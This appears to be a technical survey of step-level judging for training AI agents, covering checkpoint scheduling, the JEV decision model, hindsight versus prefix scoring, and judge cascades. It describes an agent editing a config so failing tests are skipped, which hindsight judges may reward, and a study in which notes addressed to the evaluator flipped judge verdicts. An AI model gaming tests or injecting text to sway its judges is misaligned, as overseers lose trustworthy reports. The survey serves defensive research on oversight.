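*Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a whole run gets one score. The score is the quality of the final answer multiplied by the share of tool calls that made the model more certain. If the answer is worth 0.8 and six of ten calls made the model more certain, the run scores 0.48. Every token in the run gets the same credit, including those in the other four calls. The paper calls this kind of credit stable but coarse.

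Over many runs, the useful actions should still score higher on average, but it takes more data to detect the difference. If a block's score is the sum of ten step scores that vary independently, it has ten times the variance of a single step's score. The developer would then need roughly ten times as many runs to estimate one action's value equally well. With caching, checking every tenth step makes judging each run only 5.6 times cheaper, so judging could cost more overall when the scores are used for training.

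That estimate assumes that every step's score is informative, which may not be true. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026), an agent trained with sparse rewards reached 68%, compared with 54% for one trained with dense rewards. The paper attributes 70% of the gap to a higher learning rate, but another quarter to much of the dense-reward training going to turns that did little to distinguish good runs from bad ones.

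The judge could instead label each of the ten steps separately at each checkpoint, which would make its answer only slightly longer. But for nine of the ten steps, it would already have seen what happened next, which is hindsight judging on a small scale. To keep MONA's protection, the developer would have to treat the ten steps as one large action, and a hack could then happen entirely within that action.

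### Choosing where to check

Checks can be spaced unevenly, and a completed subgoal is a natural place for one. In OSWorld-Pro, about one step in ten completes a subgoal, so this would take about as many judge calls as checking every tenth step. But a stuck agent completes no subgoals and would never trigger a check, so the developer also needs to set a maximum number of steps between checks.

Sometimes the environment shows progress without a judge. *SWE-MILE* (2026), a training method for coding agents, tracks the state of the tests and how many of the relevant files the agent has inspected. The list of relevant files comes from the dataset or from the known correct fix, so this works in training but not on a new problem.

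Another option is to check when the agent is uncertain, which a developer can estimate from the agent's token probabilities with little extra compute. This method misses confident mistakes. In one of Naik and colleagues' examples, a wrong file path made every audio clip load as silence, and the agent labelled all 158,538 of them "unknown" without any error message. Their reviewer found the problem by inspecting the predictions. A reviewer that runs on a regular schedule does this whether or not anything looks wrong.

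*Cadence* (2026) uses the judge's own verdicts to set the interval between checks, so it needs no extra calls to schedule them. The interval grows while a coding agent is doing well and shrinks after a severe failure. The judge evaluates only the steps since the last check, so it could miss a conflict with something the agent learned much earlier. On the reference trajectory, 20 calls that each read the prompt and ten steps would use 320,000 tokens, or $1.28 without caching.

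A developer could also check steps at random, so that an agent in training can't learn when the checks come. Giving each step a one-in-ten chance of a check requires about as many checks as checking every tenth step, but doubles the average wait from a given step to the next check, to nine steps. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) analyses a related trade-off for a system that decides when a model may act on its own. Running the expensive verifier on a random tenth of cases keeps the system's guarantee valid, but can raise the bound on the expected time to certify a threshold by up to a factor of ten.

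### WebJudge and the cost of finding key steps

Finding the important steps can take one model call per step. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebJudge to decide whether web agents had completed the 300 tasks in the Online-Mind2Web benchmark. WebJudge lists the task's key requirements, scores each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance, and gives a verdict based on the relevant screenshots and the list of actions. A run with 200 screenshots therefore needs about 202 calls.

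Selecting screenshots improves the verdict. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, compared with 78.7% for a method that used all the screenshots and 79.5% for one that used only the last. But WebJudge chooses evidence after the run and judges only the outcome, so these results don't show that the same selection would find good moments to intervene.

To cut the cost, Xue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to score the screenshots. This left two calls to a large model per run and raised agreement to 87.0%, though the small model still has to process every screenshot. The original design is still in use, and *FocusMem* (2026) describes it with one image per call and at most fifty screenshots kept for the verdict. In *StructAgent* (2026), a similar judge built on a 27-billion-parameter model agreed with people on 129 of 150 examples.

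Calling a selector at every step can cost less than judging every step if each call is short. If the selector read only the 1,000-token prompt and one step of the reference trajectory at a time, its 200 calls would cost $2.00 without caching. Adding 20 cached checkpoints would bring the total to $4.35, about a third of the cost of cached prefix judging. A selector that had to read the whole record to recognise an important step would save nothing unless it was a much cheaper model.

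### Harm between checkpoints

A check at step 50 comes too late to stop an email that the agent sent at step 43. If the judge reviews only every tenth action before it runs, then on average nine out of ten irreversible actions will run unchecked.

Fan and colleagues' benchmark shows that errors are common enough for this to matter. Even in successful runs on its customer-service tasks, 8% of the steps were wrong, or about one per run. In failed runs, 48% were wrong, and the first error tended to come later, often when the agent broke a policy or misunderstood a new request. But the benchmark doesn't measure how many of these errors were irreversible, since its −1 label covers both a misread search result and a deleted file. Judging every step wouldn't catch every error, because the best model tested correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in only 65.8% of runs.

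The usual reply is that judging can wait when the work is reversible. If a coding agent works on a copy of a project, the developer can save that copy at each checkpoint and restore an earlier version when the judge finds a problem, losing only the steps taken since that version was saved. Restoring a saved version doesn't undo payments, sent messages or data leaks.

Irreversible actions can be judged on a different schedule from the rest. Suppose the reference trajectory contains five irreversible actions, and the developer adds a check before each one. With caching, each extra call costs about 6 cents, so the total rises from $2.35 to about $2.65. This is still far less than $13.22, and the added checks cover the actions for which delay is most dangerous.

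The developer still has to recognise those actions in advance. A simple rule is enough for a tool that only sends emails, but a click on "OK" may confirm a purchase, and a harmless-looking script may delete a database. Listing the actions known to be safe and checking everything else is more cautious than listing the dangerous ones, because unfamiliar actions then get checked.

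## JEV: a decision model that scores every action in training

Developers skip judging some steps because each judgment by a frontier model is expensive. A decision model is cheap enough for them to go back to scoring every step. It takes some text and a question with a fixed set of possible answers, and returns an answer with a probability instead of a written explanation.

### Why a probability is cheap

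A language model can process its whole input in one pass, but it needs another pass for each token it writes. This is partly why output tokens cost so much more than input tokens. A decision model often needs only the first pass. *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, a test by the email-security company Abnormal, estimates that an answer therefore costs about as much as reading the input.

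Developers can get much the same thing from an ordinary language model by asking it a yes-or-no question and looking at the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its answer. The score is

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

so probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20 give a score of 0.75.

The drawback is that the judge gives no written reasons for its scores. PromptQL's *How Does Jev Handle Governance and Human Review?* notes that a written rationale would have to come from a person or a general language model. Writing out reasons may also improve the judgment, as suggested by the fact that Web-Shepherd did worse without written feedback.

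### JEV, Decider v1.2 and GPT Decisions

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested three decision models. JEV, from TypeSafe AI, was the first of them to become public. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), TypeSafe released it in early access on 15 September 2026. JEV can choose among named options, rate something against a rubric, or estimate the probability that a statement is true. Developers can use it only through an API, and Liu and colleagues say that TypeSafe has not disclosed which base model it used or how it adapted that model.

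Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, collects what TypeSafe has said about the design. JEV processes text in both directions, so its reading of each word can draw on the words after it as well as those before. TypeSafe trains it to be calibrated, which means that answers it gives an 80% probability should be right about 80% of the time. The training uses penalties such as

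(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it is no. If the answer is yes in 70% of such cases, always stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, while stating 1.0 gives 0.30. The model therefore does best by stating the true frequency. The full training procedure and the model's size remain unpublished.

Perplexity AI made Decider v1.2, an open-weights model, by fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model. OpenAI built GPT Decisions on its general model GPT-6 Luna but hasn't disclosed how. Like JEV, GPT Decisions is available only through an API.

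TypeSafe's claims about speed and calibration need independent checks. Abnormal compared 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails, and both JEV and OpenAI's Decisions API did well for their price. But when Abnormal required 99% of flagged emails to be real attacks, most models caught only a small fraction of the attacks. JEV remained competitive only on price, while OpenAI's model did much better. Sorting emails is also quite different from judging a step in an agent's run, where there may be no definite answer to check a probability against.

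### A poor agent on ordered tasks

Liu and colleagues first had the decision models choose an agent's actions themselves. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, JEV completed 42.9% of the tasks. It completed 70.8% of tasks that involved putting two objects somewhere in either order, but only 14.7% of those that required cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it in place. In many failures, the agent stood at the right table and put down a mug it had not heated.

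They then examined 116 moments like this one. Given the full goal, such as putting a heated mug on the side table, JEV assigned 63.8% of its probability to putting the object down and 14.6% to the steps that had to come first. When the researchers shortened the goal to heating a mug, those steps received 77.6%. JEV could identify the required steps, but it favored the easier subgoal when the goal included both. Adding a reminder to consider dependencies changed success by only −2.8 to +5.2 points across six models, including three versions of general language models.

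### What the judge sees and what it is asked

Liu and colleagues then used the same models to judge recorded actions, varying the context and the question. In prefix judging, the model saw the record up to and including the action, but not the observation that followed. In hindsight judging, it saw the whole trajectory, but not the environment's success or failure result. In both cases, they left out the agent's private reasoning so that an agent couldn't raise its score by describing a bad action favourably.

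The two questions were:

- **Will the task succeed?** The judge estimates what AgentPRM calls promise, here the chance that the agent finishes within its remaining steps after taking this action.
- **Did this action help?** The judge estimates whether the action made a useful contribution to the goal. The instructions add that "Later success does not make an unnecessary detour useful", and that later failure doesn't cancel earlier progress.

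When JEV is given the whole trajectory, asking it about success is little help in judging individual actions, because they all share the same outcome. On 462 ALFWorld trajectories, its average score on this question was 0.63 for actions that completed a subgoal and 0.58 for actions that changed nothing. When JEV was asked whether the action had helped, the averages were 0.66 and 0.30. Within a single trajectory, the average gap between the two kinds of action was 0.05 with the first question and 0.36 with the second.

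One run shows the effect of hindsight. The agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug in cold, took it out, heated it and put it back. JEV scored whether each of the 12 actions helped, and the table gives some of those scores.

| Action | Prefix | With the next observation | Whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Look around again | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 6. Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
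| 7. Take the mug back out | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 8. Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 9. Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 10. Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 12. Put the hot mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Given only the prefix, JEV made the same mistake as a judge that it had made as an agent. It scored putting the mug away cold above going to heat it. Adding the next observation made this worse, because it confirmed that the mug was in the cabinet. Only the later steps showed what opening the microwave was for. Even with those steps and the instruction about detours, JEV scored the pointless trip to the cabinet above going to the microwave.

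The improvement extends beyond one run. Among runs that succeeded from the 116 moments, JEV's average score for the first action rose from 0.41 with only the prefix to 0.59 with the whole trajectory, and the other five models showed the same pattern. That result alone could mean that a judge scores every action higher when the trajectory shows that the run went well. The mug example counts against this explanation, because the score for putting the cold mug away fell and the score for looking around again barely changed.

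These judges still make many mistakes. Liu and colleagues counted the actions in a run that completed a subgoal, took the same number of top-scoring actions, and checked what share of the subgoal-completing actions were missing. Given the whole trajectory and asked whether each action helped, Decider v1.2 missed 36.5%, while the Qwen model it came from missed 49.6% when prompted to write a score. GPT Decisions missed 50.2% and GPT-6 Luna missed 54.1%. Decider also cost 43% less per score than the Qwen model, and GPT Decisions cost 28% less than GPT-6 Luna. But Liu and colleagues switched off reasoning in the general models, so the comparison doesn't show how decision models would do against a frontier judge that reasons in writing.

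Reading the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from the ordinary Qwen model was a reasonable alternative. It missed 41.8% of the useful actions and was the best of the six at finding actions that changed nothing. However, each score cost about 1.5 times as much as one from Decider v1.2.

### Adding the scores to the reward

For the training experiment, Liu and colleagues used JEV to score the actions of small Qwen2.5 agents. The agents learned by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that runs several attempts at each task and compares their results. The outcome advantage measures how much better or worse an attempt did than the average of its group, divided by the standard deviation. In its basic form it is the same for every action in an attempt, and JEV's scores add a part that differs from action to action:

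advantage of an action = outcome advantage + 0.5 × (its score − average score in the group)

The group average covers every action in all eight attempts at the task. Subtracting it makes the adjustment positive for actions that JEV rates above average and negative for the rest.

Suppose the group average equals the average in the heated-mug run. With prefix scores, that average is about 0.51, so putting the cold mug away gets 0.5 × (0.79 − 0.51) = +0.14, and opening the microwave gets −0.15. With hindsight scores, the average is about 0.62 and the same two actions get −0.01 and +0.07, so training encourages opening the microwave instead of putting the cold mug away.

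If half the attempts in a group succeed and all have the same length, the outcome advantage is about +1 for the successes and −1 for the failures, so the adjustments are fairly small by comparison. But if all eight attempts fail, their outcome advantages are zero and JEV's scores provide nearly all the information about which actions to encourage, so a bias in the judge would matter most in these groups.

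### Results on ALFWorld and WebShop

The table shows success rates for an agent with 1.5 billion parameters. The middle column covers the ALFWorld tasks where the agent has to clean, heat or cool an object first.

| Training | ALFWorld, all tasks | ALFWorld, ordered tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 72.8% | – | 56.8% |
| Prefix, will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 75.0% | 67.7% |
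| Prefix, did this action help? | 78.3% | 79.9% | 66.6% |
| Hindsight, will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 70.6% | 68.3% |
| Hindsight, did this action help? | 82.9% | 86.8% | 71.4% |

JEV gave the best results in both environments when it used the whole trajectory to judge whether each action helped. Agents trained this way were also faster. On WebShop, the simulated shop, they completed 50.7% of tasks within five actions, compared with 27.7% to 45.4% for the other ways of using JEV. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, the same method reached 83.8% on ALFWorld and 73.6% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for training on outcomes alone.

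An agent trained on JEV's hindsight scores also far outperforms JEV itself, completing 86.8% of the ordered tasks, compared with only 14.7% when JEV chooses the actions. A developer choosing a judge should therefore test how well it judges recorded runs, which is much more informative than how well it performs the task.

The comparison with outcome-only training is less certain than it looks in the table, because Liu and colleagues took that baseline's results from the paper that introduced GiGPO instead of running it themselves. Some of the gap may come from differences in set-up. They also left out GiGPO itself, although it gives credit to individual steps without a judge. The advantage over the other ways of using JEV is small. The ALFWorld percentages correspond to a test of 140 tasks, so the lead of 3.9 points over the next-best method is between five and six tasks. Liu and colleagues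 repeated the evaluation three times, but apparently trained each agent only once.

### What the scoring cost

Training lasted 150 rounds, with 16 tasks per round and eight attempts at each task, for a total of 19,200 attempts. If every attempt had reached the limit of 30 actions, JEV would have made 576,000 judgments. JEV costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and output is free. The four training runs that used the best method each cost between $22.21 and $30.07 in JEV fees, not counting the computing to train the agent.

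The $30.07 training run for the smaller agent on ALFWorld works out to about 716 million input tokens. At $4 per million, that many tokens would cost about $2,860. If every agent run during training had used all 30 actions, each judgment would have taken about 1,240 input tokens and cost about 0.005 cents. Many agent runs probably ended earlier, in which case there were fewer judgments and each used more tokens on average.

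But the hundredfold saving assumes that the frontier judge makes a separate call for every action, which hindsight judging doesn't require. The judge could read each finished run once and label all its actions together, as in OSWorld-Pro. If runs averaged 15 to 30 actions, the input for labeling all 19,200 actions would cost roughly $95 to $190 at the illustrative price, plus the cost of writing the labels. JEV is still several times cheaper, but a developer who trusts a frontier judge more might pay the difference.

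### The reference trajectory with JEV

Scoring the reference trajectory from prefixes requires reading 30.35 million tokens, which costs $1.27. Scoring with hindsight includes the whole 301,000-token record in each of the 200 requests, which brings the total to 60.2 million tokens and costs $2.53.

| Method | Input cost |
|---|---|
| JEV, prefixes, 200 requests | $1.27 |
| JEV, hindsight, 200 requests | $2.53 |
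| Small trained judge, at Web-Shepherd's cost per judgment | $0.93 |
| Frontier judge, cached prefixes | $13.22 |
| Frontier judge, one reading | $1.20 |

These figures assume that the record fits within JEV's input limit, which is far from certain. Roitman reports that version 1.14 accepts longer inputs but does not state the limit. Liu and colleagues used version 1.13.

JEV probably can't save more through prompt caching. An ordinary language model processes each token using only the text before it, so its stored results stay valid when a new step is added at the end. If JEV processes text in both directions, a new step changes the results for everything before it. The amount of text JEV processes still grows with the square of the number of steps, but processing it is much cheaper.

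Hindsight judging allows a different saving, because all 200 questions about a trajectory refer to the same record and TypeSafe lets developers send several questions about the same text in one request. If TypeSafe charges for the record once and each question takes about 100 tokens, the total is 321,000 tokens, or less than one and a half cents. JEV answers each question independently, so one label can't influence the next, as it can when a language model writes all its labels in a single answer. Liu and colleagues sent a separate request for each action, so their bills don't include this saving.

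For the earlier example of training on 8,000 runs of 200 steps, JEV would cost about $10,200 with prefixes, compared with $106,000 for a frontier judge with caching.

### Longer runs and live judging

All the evidence comes from two text environments with short runs, at most 30 actions on ALFWorld and 15 on WebShop. Liu and colleagues say it is an open question whether the method works for software engineering and other long tasks. In the mug example, the reason for opening the microwave became clear one step later. In a 200-step run, the agent might not use a file until 150 steps after creating it, and the judge would have to find the connection in a much longer record. The two environments also have clear subgoals and simple actions, whereas a coding agent may spend many steps on investigation that is hard to classify as helpful or unhelpful.

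JEV is fast enough to judge actions during a run. TypeSafe reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds, depending on input length, so even the slowest would add less than two minutes over 200 steps. Accuracy is the larger problem, because a judgment made during the run can draw only on the steps so far. In the mug example, a filter using JEV's scores would have allowed the agent to put the cold mug away and might have stopped it from opening the microwave. Liu and colleagues consider decision models better suited to scoring finished runs than to filtering actions during a run.

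### The conflict with MONA

The best-performing method in this experiment uses hindsight scores, which are useful because they include a step's observed consequences. Farquhar and colleagues argue against this in MONA, which keeps those consequences out of the step's reward.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, because nothing that happens after an action affects the reward for that action. A hindsight score for step 12 can depend on everything up to step 200, so the proof no longer applies and the agent again has a reason to influence what happens later.

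Suppose a coding agent changes a configuration file at step 12, and at step 90 the change causes the test suite to skip the tests that would have failed. A judge given only the run up to the edit scores it low because it has no obvious purpose. A hindsight judge is also given the later steps, which show the tests passing. If it doesn't identify why they passed, it may conclude that the edit helped and reward the agent for setting up a hack.

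However, a hindsight judge might detect that the tests were skipped and penalise both steps, which a prefix judge could hardly do at step 12. Hindsight can therefore help against hacks the judge can recognise. MONA is meant for hacks the judge can't recognise, and in those cases evidence that the plan worked makes the judge more likely to reward it. JEV gives no reasons for its scores, so a developer would also find it hard to tell why a score had gone up.

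This is an argument, not an experimental result about JEV. Liu and colleagues measured whether agents completed their tasks, not whether they learned to cheat, and their environments left little room for cheating because the measured outcome was close to the real goal. The nearest test is the MONA paper's loan experiment in which the hack returned, but approval in that experiment was the quality of a later decision rather than the opinion of a judge who had read the finished run. A direct test would be to train two agents in an environment with a known multi-step hack, using the same judge and question for both, but showing the judge the later steps for only one agent.

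To turn Liu and colleagues' method into MONA, a developer would have to switch JEV to prefixes and also remove the outcome advantage, because every version of their training rewards the final outcome. Asking from the prefix whether the task will succeed is close to one of the forecasts that the MONA paper recommends. Agents trained with this question scored 3.9 points lower than the best method on ALFWorld and 3.7 lower on WebShop, but their training still included the outcome reward.

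Without the outcome reward, JEV's mistakes would probably do more harm. Farquhar and colleagues found that MONA can work well even with noisy forecasts, but JEV's errors on ordered tasks are systematic. It scores preparation too low when an easier subgoal is within reach, so an agent trained only on its scores could learn to put the mug away without heating it.

Showing the judge a few later steps might be a compromise. JEV's score for opening the microwave rose from 0.18 to 0.66 once the record included heating the mug and the observation after it. The early steps of a hack could earn extra credit only if the hack paid off within the steps shown. Liu and colleagues tested such partial records only for judging, so it is unknown whether they would train an agent as well as full hindsight.

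## Cascades that start with JEV: passing on uncertain cases

JEV returns a probability with every verdict, so a developer can see which verdicts it was least sure of and pay a stronger judge to look only at those. This is a confidence cascade. It works like this:

1. The cheap judge gives a probability to each possible label, such as 0.72 for "helped" and 0.28 for "did not help".
2. The larger number, 0.72, is its confidence.
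3. If the confidence reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, the verdict stands.
4. If not, the cascade escalates the case to the stronger judge, whose verdict replaces the first one.

Let c1 be the cost of a cheap judgment, c2 the cost of a strong one, and p the share of cases escalated. Every case costs c1, and a share p also costs c2, so the expected cost per case is

c1 + p·c2

Using the strong judge for everything costs c2. The cascade is cheaper when c1 + p·c2 < c2, or

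p < 1 − c1/c2

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured fees on short judging tasks of $0.044 per 1,000 judgments for JEV and $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices the cascade saves money unless it escalates more than 99.6% of cases, so the difficulty is saving money without losing accuracy.

### Calibration and ranking

The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share that were right. If verdicts in one bin average 0.95 and 91% of them are right, the gap is 0.04. The measure is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, found a calibration error of 0.019 for JEV 1.14 on choices between two answers, the lowest of any judge tested. Four general language models, including Claude Opus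 5.5, had calibration errors of 0.038 to 0.087.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful cascade. A judge that guesses on every case and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the cascade would have to escalate everything. Roitman describes a similar case, CLM-v0.1-8B, a decision model that did little better than chance on several judging benchmarks. A simple correction reduced its calibration error to 0.062 or less, but a cascade that had to keep 97% of the strong judge's accuracy still escalated 92–100% of cases.

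The most important requirement for a cascade is that wrong verdicts have lower confidence than right ones. The developer can then make up for poor calibration by moving the threshold. For JEV, Li and colleagues found that a right verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one 88% of the time on RewardBench, which mostly tests ordinary preferences between chatbot answers. The figure was 73% on JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out which answer is correct. Random confidence scores would give 50% on either benchmark.

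### Setting the threshold

Two years before JEV, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, proposed a cascade that guarantees a level of agreement with people chosen by the developer. It accepts a judge's verdict only when the judge's confidence is high enough to meet that level. One test used part of Chatbot Arena, a collection of human choices between chatbot answers, on which GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement by itself. The cascade guaranteed more than 80%, even though it used models as small as Mistral-7B. It gave a verdict on almost 80% of the cases, so a developer who used it to approve an agent's actions would need another way to handle about a fifth of them.

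A guarantee like this depends on a sample of cases that people have labelled. Suppose 100 labelled cases lie above a threshold and the judge agrees with people on 90 of them. Some of that agreement may be due to chance, so the developer subtracts a margin. With a standard 95% margin, the developer can promise at most 90% − 1.645 × 3% ≈ 85% agreement.

The promise also requires that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones and that the cases are independent. Agent steps don't fit these assumptions well. Two hundred steps from one run share a task and often a misunderstanding, so they give the developer much less information than 200 unrelated cases would. An agent also changes during training, so a threshold set on its early runs may not suit later ones.

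Li and colleagues use a similar procedure but measure the cascade against the stronger judge instead of against people. They run both judges on about 100 labelled cases and choose the lowest threshold at which the cascade loses no more than two percentage points of accuracy. On one set of 100 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, which was within the limit, but with a margin for chance the loss could have been 4.3 points. Including the margin raised the threshold to 0.95.

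When Li and colleagues repeated the selection on many random samples, thresholds chosen without the margin later lost more than two points in 40–50% of trials. With the margin and 96 labels, this happened in about 5% of trials, and in 0.6% when each benchmark had its own threshold.

### What JEV-as-a-Judge found

Li and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.9 using 96 pairs of answers, then tested it on 1,610 others. They had JEV judge each pair twice, once with the answers in each order, and averaged the probabilities. They later ran the cascade live on two new sets where they expected JEV to be weak, choosing a separate threshold for each. The sets were PPE, which pairs correct and incorrect answers to questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and a second part of JudgeBench.

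| Test pairs | Threshold | Escalated | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 0.9 | 24.8% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 0.9 | 64.8% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 66.8% |
| Both together (1,610) | 0.9 | 31.5% | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41.4% |
| PPE, live (400) | 0.95 | 67.8% | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 69.3% |
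| JudgeBench, second part, live (170) | 0.99 | 89.4% | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 91.0% |

An earlier version of the paper reported 99.4% of GPT-6's accuracy at 56.8% of its fee. Those figures are for 510 of the same 1,610 pairs, and more than half of the 510 came from JudgeBench. The result depends heavily on the share of hard cases, so neither 41% nor 57% is a good estimate for a new task.

The cascade cost 41.4% as much as judging every pair with GPT-6, although it escalated only 31.5% of the pairs. Running JEV on every pair added less than 1%. Most of the difference arose because the escalated pairs were more expensive to judge. The reported fees imply that GPT-6 cost nearly three times as much on a JudgeBench pair as on a RewardBench pair, and the cascade escalated JudgeBench pairs more than twice as often. The formula would therefore be more accurate if c2 were the average cost of the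 escalated cases, which here was about 30% above the average for all cases.

The cascade appears to beat GPT-6 on RewardBench. This is possible in principle, since each judge got some pairs right that the other got wrong. But when a member of the research team reviewed 29 RewardBench disagreements without seeing the labels or which judge had given which verdict, the reviewer agreed with GPT-6 on 17 and with JEV on 5. The gain may therefore be partly due to faulty labels, and the evidence for the saving is stronger.

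The threshold didn't always transfer, either. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the version of the rule without a margin set the threshold at 0.7, and the cascade lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to set the threshold came from that benchmark.

Subramanian ran a second test with Claude Opus 5.5 as the stronger judge and either JEV or Perplexity's decision model as the first judge. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which answer followed the instructions, the cascades scored 90.7–91.7%, compared with 91.7% for Opus alone, and escalated 10–17% of cases. On JudgeBench, they escalated 41–60% of cases and still scored two to three points below Opus. This fits the earlier pattern of large savings on easy judgments and small savings on hard ones.

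### When both judges make the same mistake

Escalating a case helps only if the stronger judge gets it right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested how often that happens when judges apply written criteria to essays, dialogues and other text. It compared JEV with three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on 5,003 judgments in nine panels, using material that people had already judged. Seven of the panels mostly used ordered rating scales.

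The researchers took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of those seven panels. The language models gave 252 verdicts on these 84 cases, and 242 (96%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have repeated it. Perplexity's Decider v1.1 showed a similar but weaker pattern, at 86.5% compared with an expected 48%.

Rao and Callison-Burch then used the recorded verdicts to calculate how cascades starting with JEV would have performed. In the table, the "after the fact" column uses the threshold that works best on the same cases used for scoring, which overstates the cascade's performance. For the next column, they chose the threshold on half of the data and scored it on the other half. Both columns compare the cascade with the best single judge, which is sometimes JEV. The last column gives the cost of a cascade that matches the best language model.

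| Panel | Best single judge | Cascade, threshold chosen after the fact | Cascade, threshold chosen on other cases | Cost of matching the best language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | 81.0% | −0.4 points | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| Health advice | 79.6% | +2.0 | +1.5 | 15.6% |
| Learners' essays | 29.8% | 0.0 | −0.1 | 99.8% |
| Dialogue turns | 70.7% | −5.2 | −7.3 | 45.5% |
| Whole dialogues | 59.7% | 0.0 | −0.9 | 77.9% |
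| Assistant replies | 54.3% | +0.6 | −0.9 | 35.6% |
| Long answers | 71.5% | +0.6 | +0.6 | 39.0% |
| Dialogue replies, set 1 | 70.6% | +0.3 | −0.7 | 47.5% |
| Dialogue replies, set 2 | 74.6% | +1.3 | +0.8 | 31.3% |

With thresholds chosen fairly, the cascade was worse than the best single judge on six of the nine panels. When the stronger judge was one of the three inexpensive language models, cascades gained at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen after the fact. With more expensive models from the same companies, a cascade gained 3.7 points on the assistant replies, but the best single judge in that comparison was weak. Against the best judge from either price range, cascades with the more expensive models gained at most 1.7 points. On seven panels, though, a cascade matched the best language model for less than half its cost. Cascades saved almost nothing on the learners' essays,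 where JEV's confidence did not predict its errors. On the dialogue turns, the best judge was JEV itself, asked to rate on a scale instead of choosing a label. Rewording the question may therefore help more than adding a second judge, at almost no extra cost.

This invented example shows why a cascade doesn't remove errors that JEV makes with high confidence and the stronger judge shares. JEV judges 1,000 steps and gets 100 wrong. Its confidence is low on 300 steps, which contain 60 of the errors, and high on the other 700, which contain 40. The stronger judge repeats 20 of the 60 low-confidence errors and makes no new ones. The two right-hand columns differ only in how many of the 40 high-confidence errors the stronger judge repeats. One column uses the rate that Rao and Callison-Burch found, and the other uses the rate they expected.

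| Steps sent to the stronger judge | Errors left if it repeats 50% of confident errors | Errors left if it repeats 96% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| The 300 uncertain ones | 60 | 60 |
| All 1,000 | 40 | 58 |

In the last column, paying for 700 more judgments removes two errors. A higher threshold can't remove the remaining errors, because the stronger judge gives the same wrong answers. The cascade does almost as well as the stronger judge for much less money, but the developer needs a person or a check on the environment to find the errors both judges miss.

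Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether judges share mistakes using cheap and mid-priced language models, not frontier judges. Where several people had rated the material, 62 of JEV's 72 confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of a vague criterion. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. A stronger judge seems to help a good deal when it can work out the answer, and much less when the label depends on unwritten rating conventions.

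Agent steps include both kinds of judgment. There is a definite answer to whether a command deleted the wrong file, but it is less clear whether a step "made progress", and even GPT-5.6 Sol was weak on that label in OSWorld-Pro. Judges may well share more errors on these less clear judgments.

### Errors that only JEV makes

The cascade also fails when JEV is confidently wrong and the stronger judge would have been right. Li and colleagues found this on pairs where the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. When JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 7.9% of these pairs, compared with 1.5% of pairs where the right answer was the more elaborate one. GPT-6's accuracy depended much less on style. An agent that explains a bad action at length could make JEV confidently wrong in the same way, and the cascade would then accept JEV's verdict.

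Text written to influence the judge is a more direct risk. In an agent's run, it could appear on a web page the agent reads. When Subramanian added a note addressed to the evaluator at the end of the wrong answer, it reversed 23.3% of JEV 1.14's correct verdicts but only 0.4% of Opus 5.5's. If JEV is confident in a reversed verdict, the cascade never passes the case to the judge that would have resisted the note. Some other decision models were much more resistant, and the note reversed none of DReX-Max's correct verdicts, so a developer can test for this before choosing the first judge.

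### The reference trajectory

Prefix judging with JEV costs $1.27 for the reference trajectory, and a frontier judge costs $121.40 without caching. If the escalated steps are spread evenly over the run, a cascade that escalates a share p costs

$1.27 + p × $121.40

With caching, the frontier judge must still read nearly all of the record once at full price, so the cost falls more slowly than the number of calls. The total is about $2.36 + p × $12.14. The table applies the escalated shares that Li and colleagues measured. It counts only input and uses the illustrative prices.

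| Escalated | Where that share was measured | No caching | Cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8% | RewardBench | $31.38 | $5.37 |
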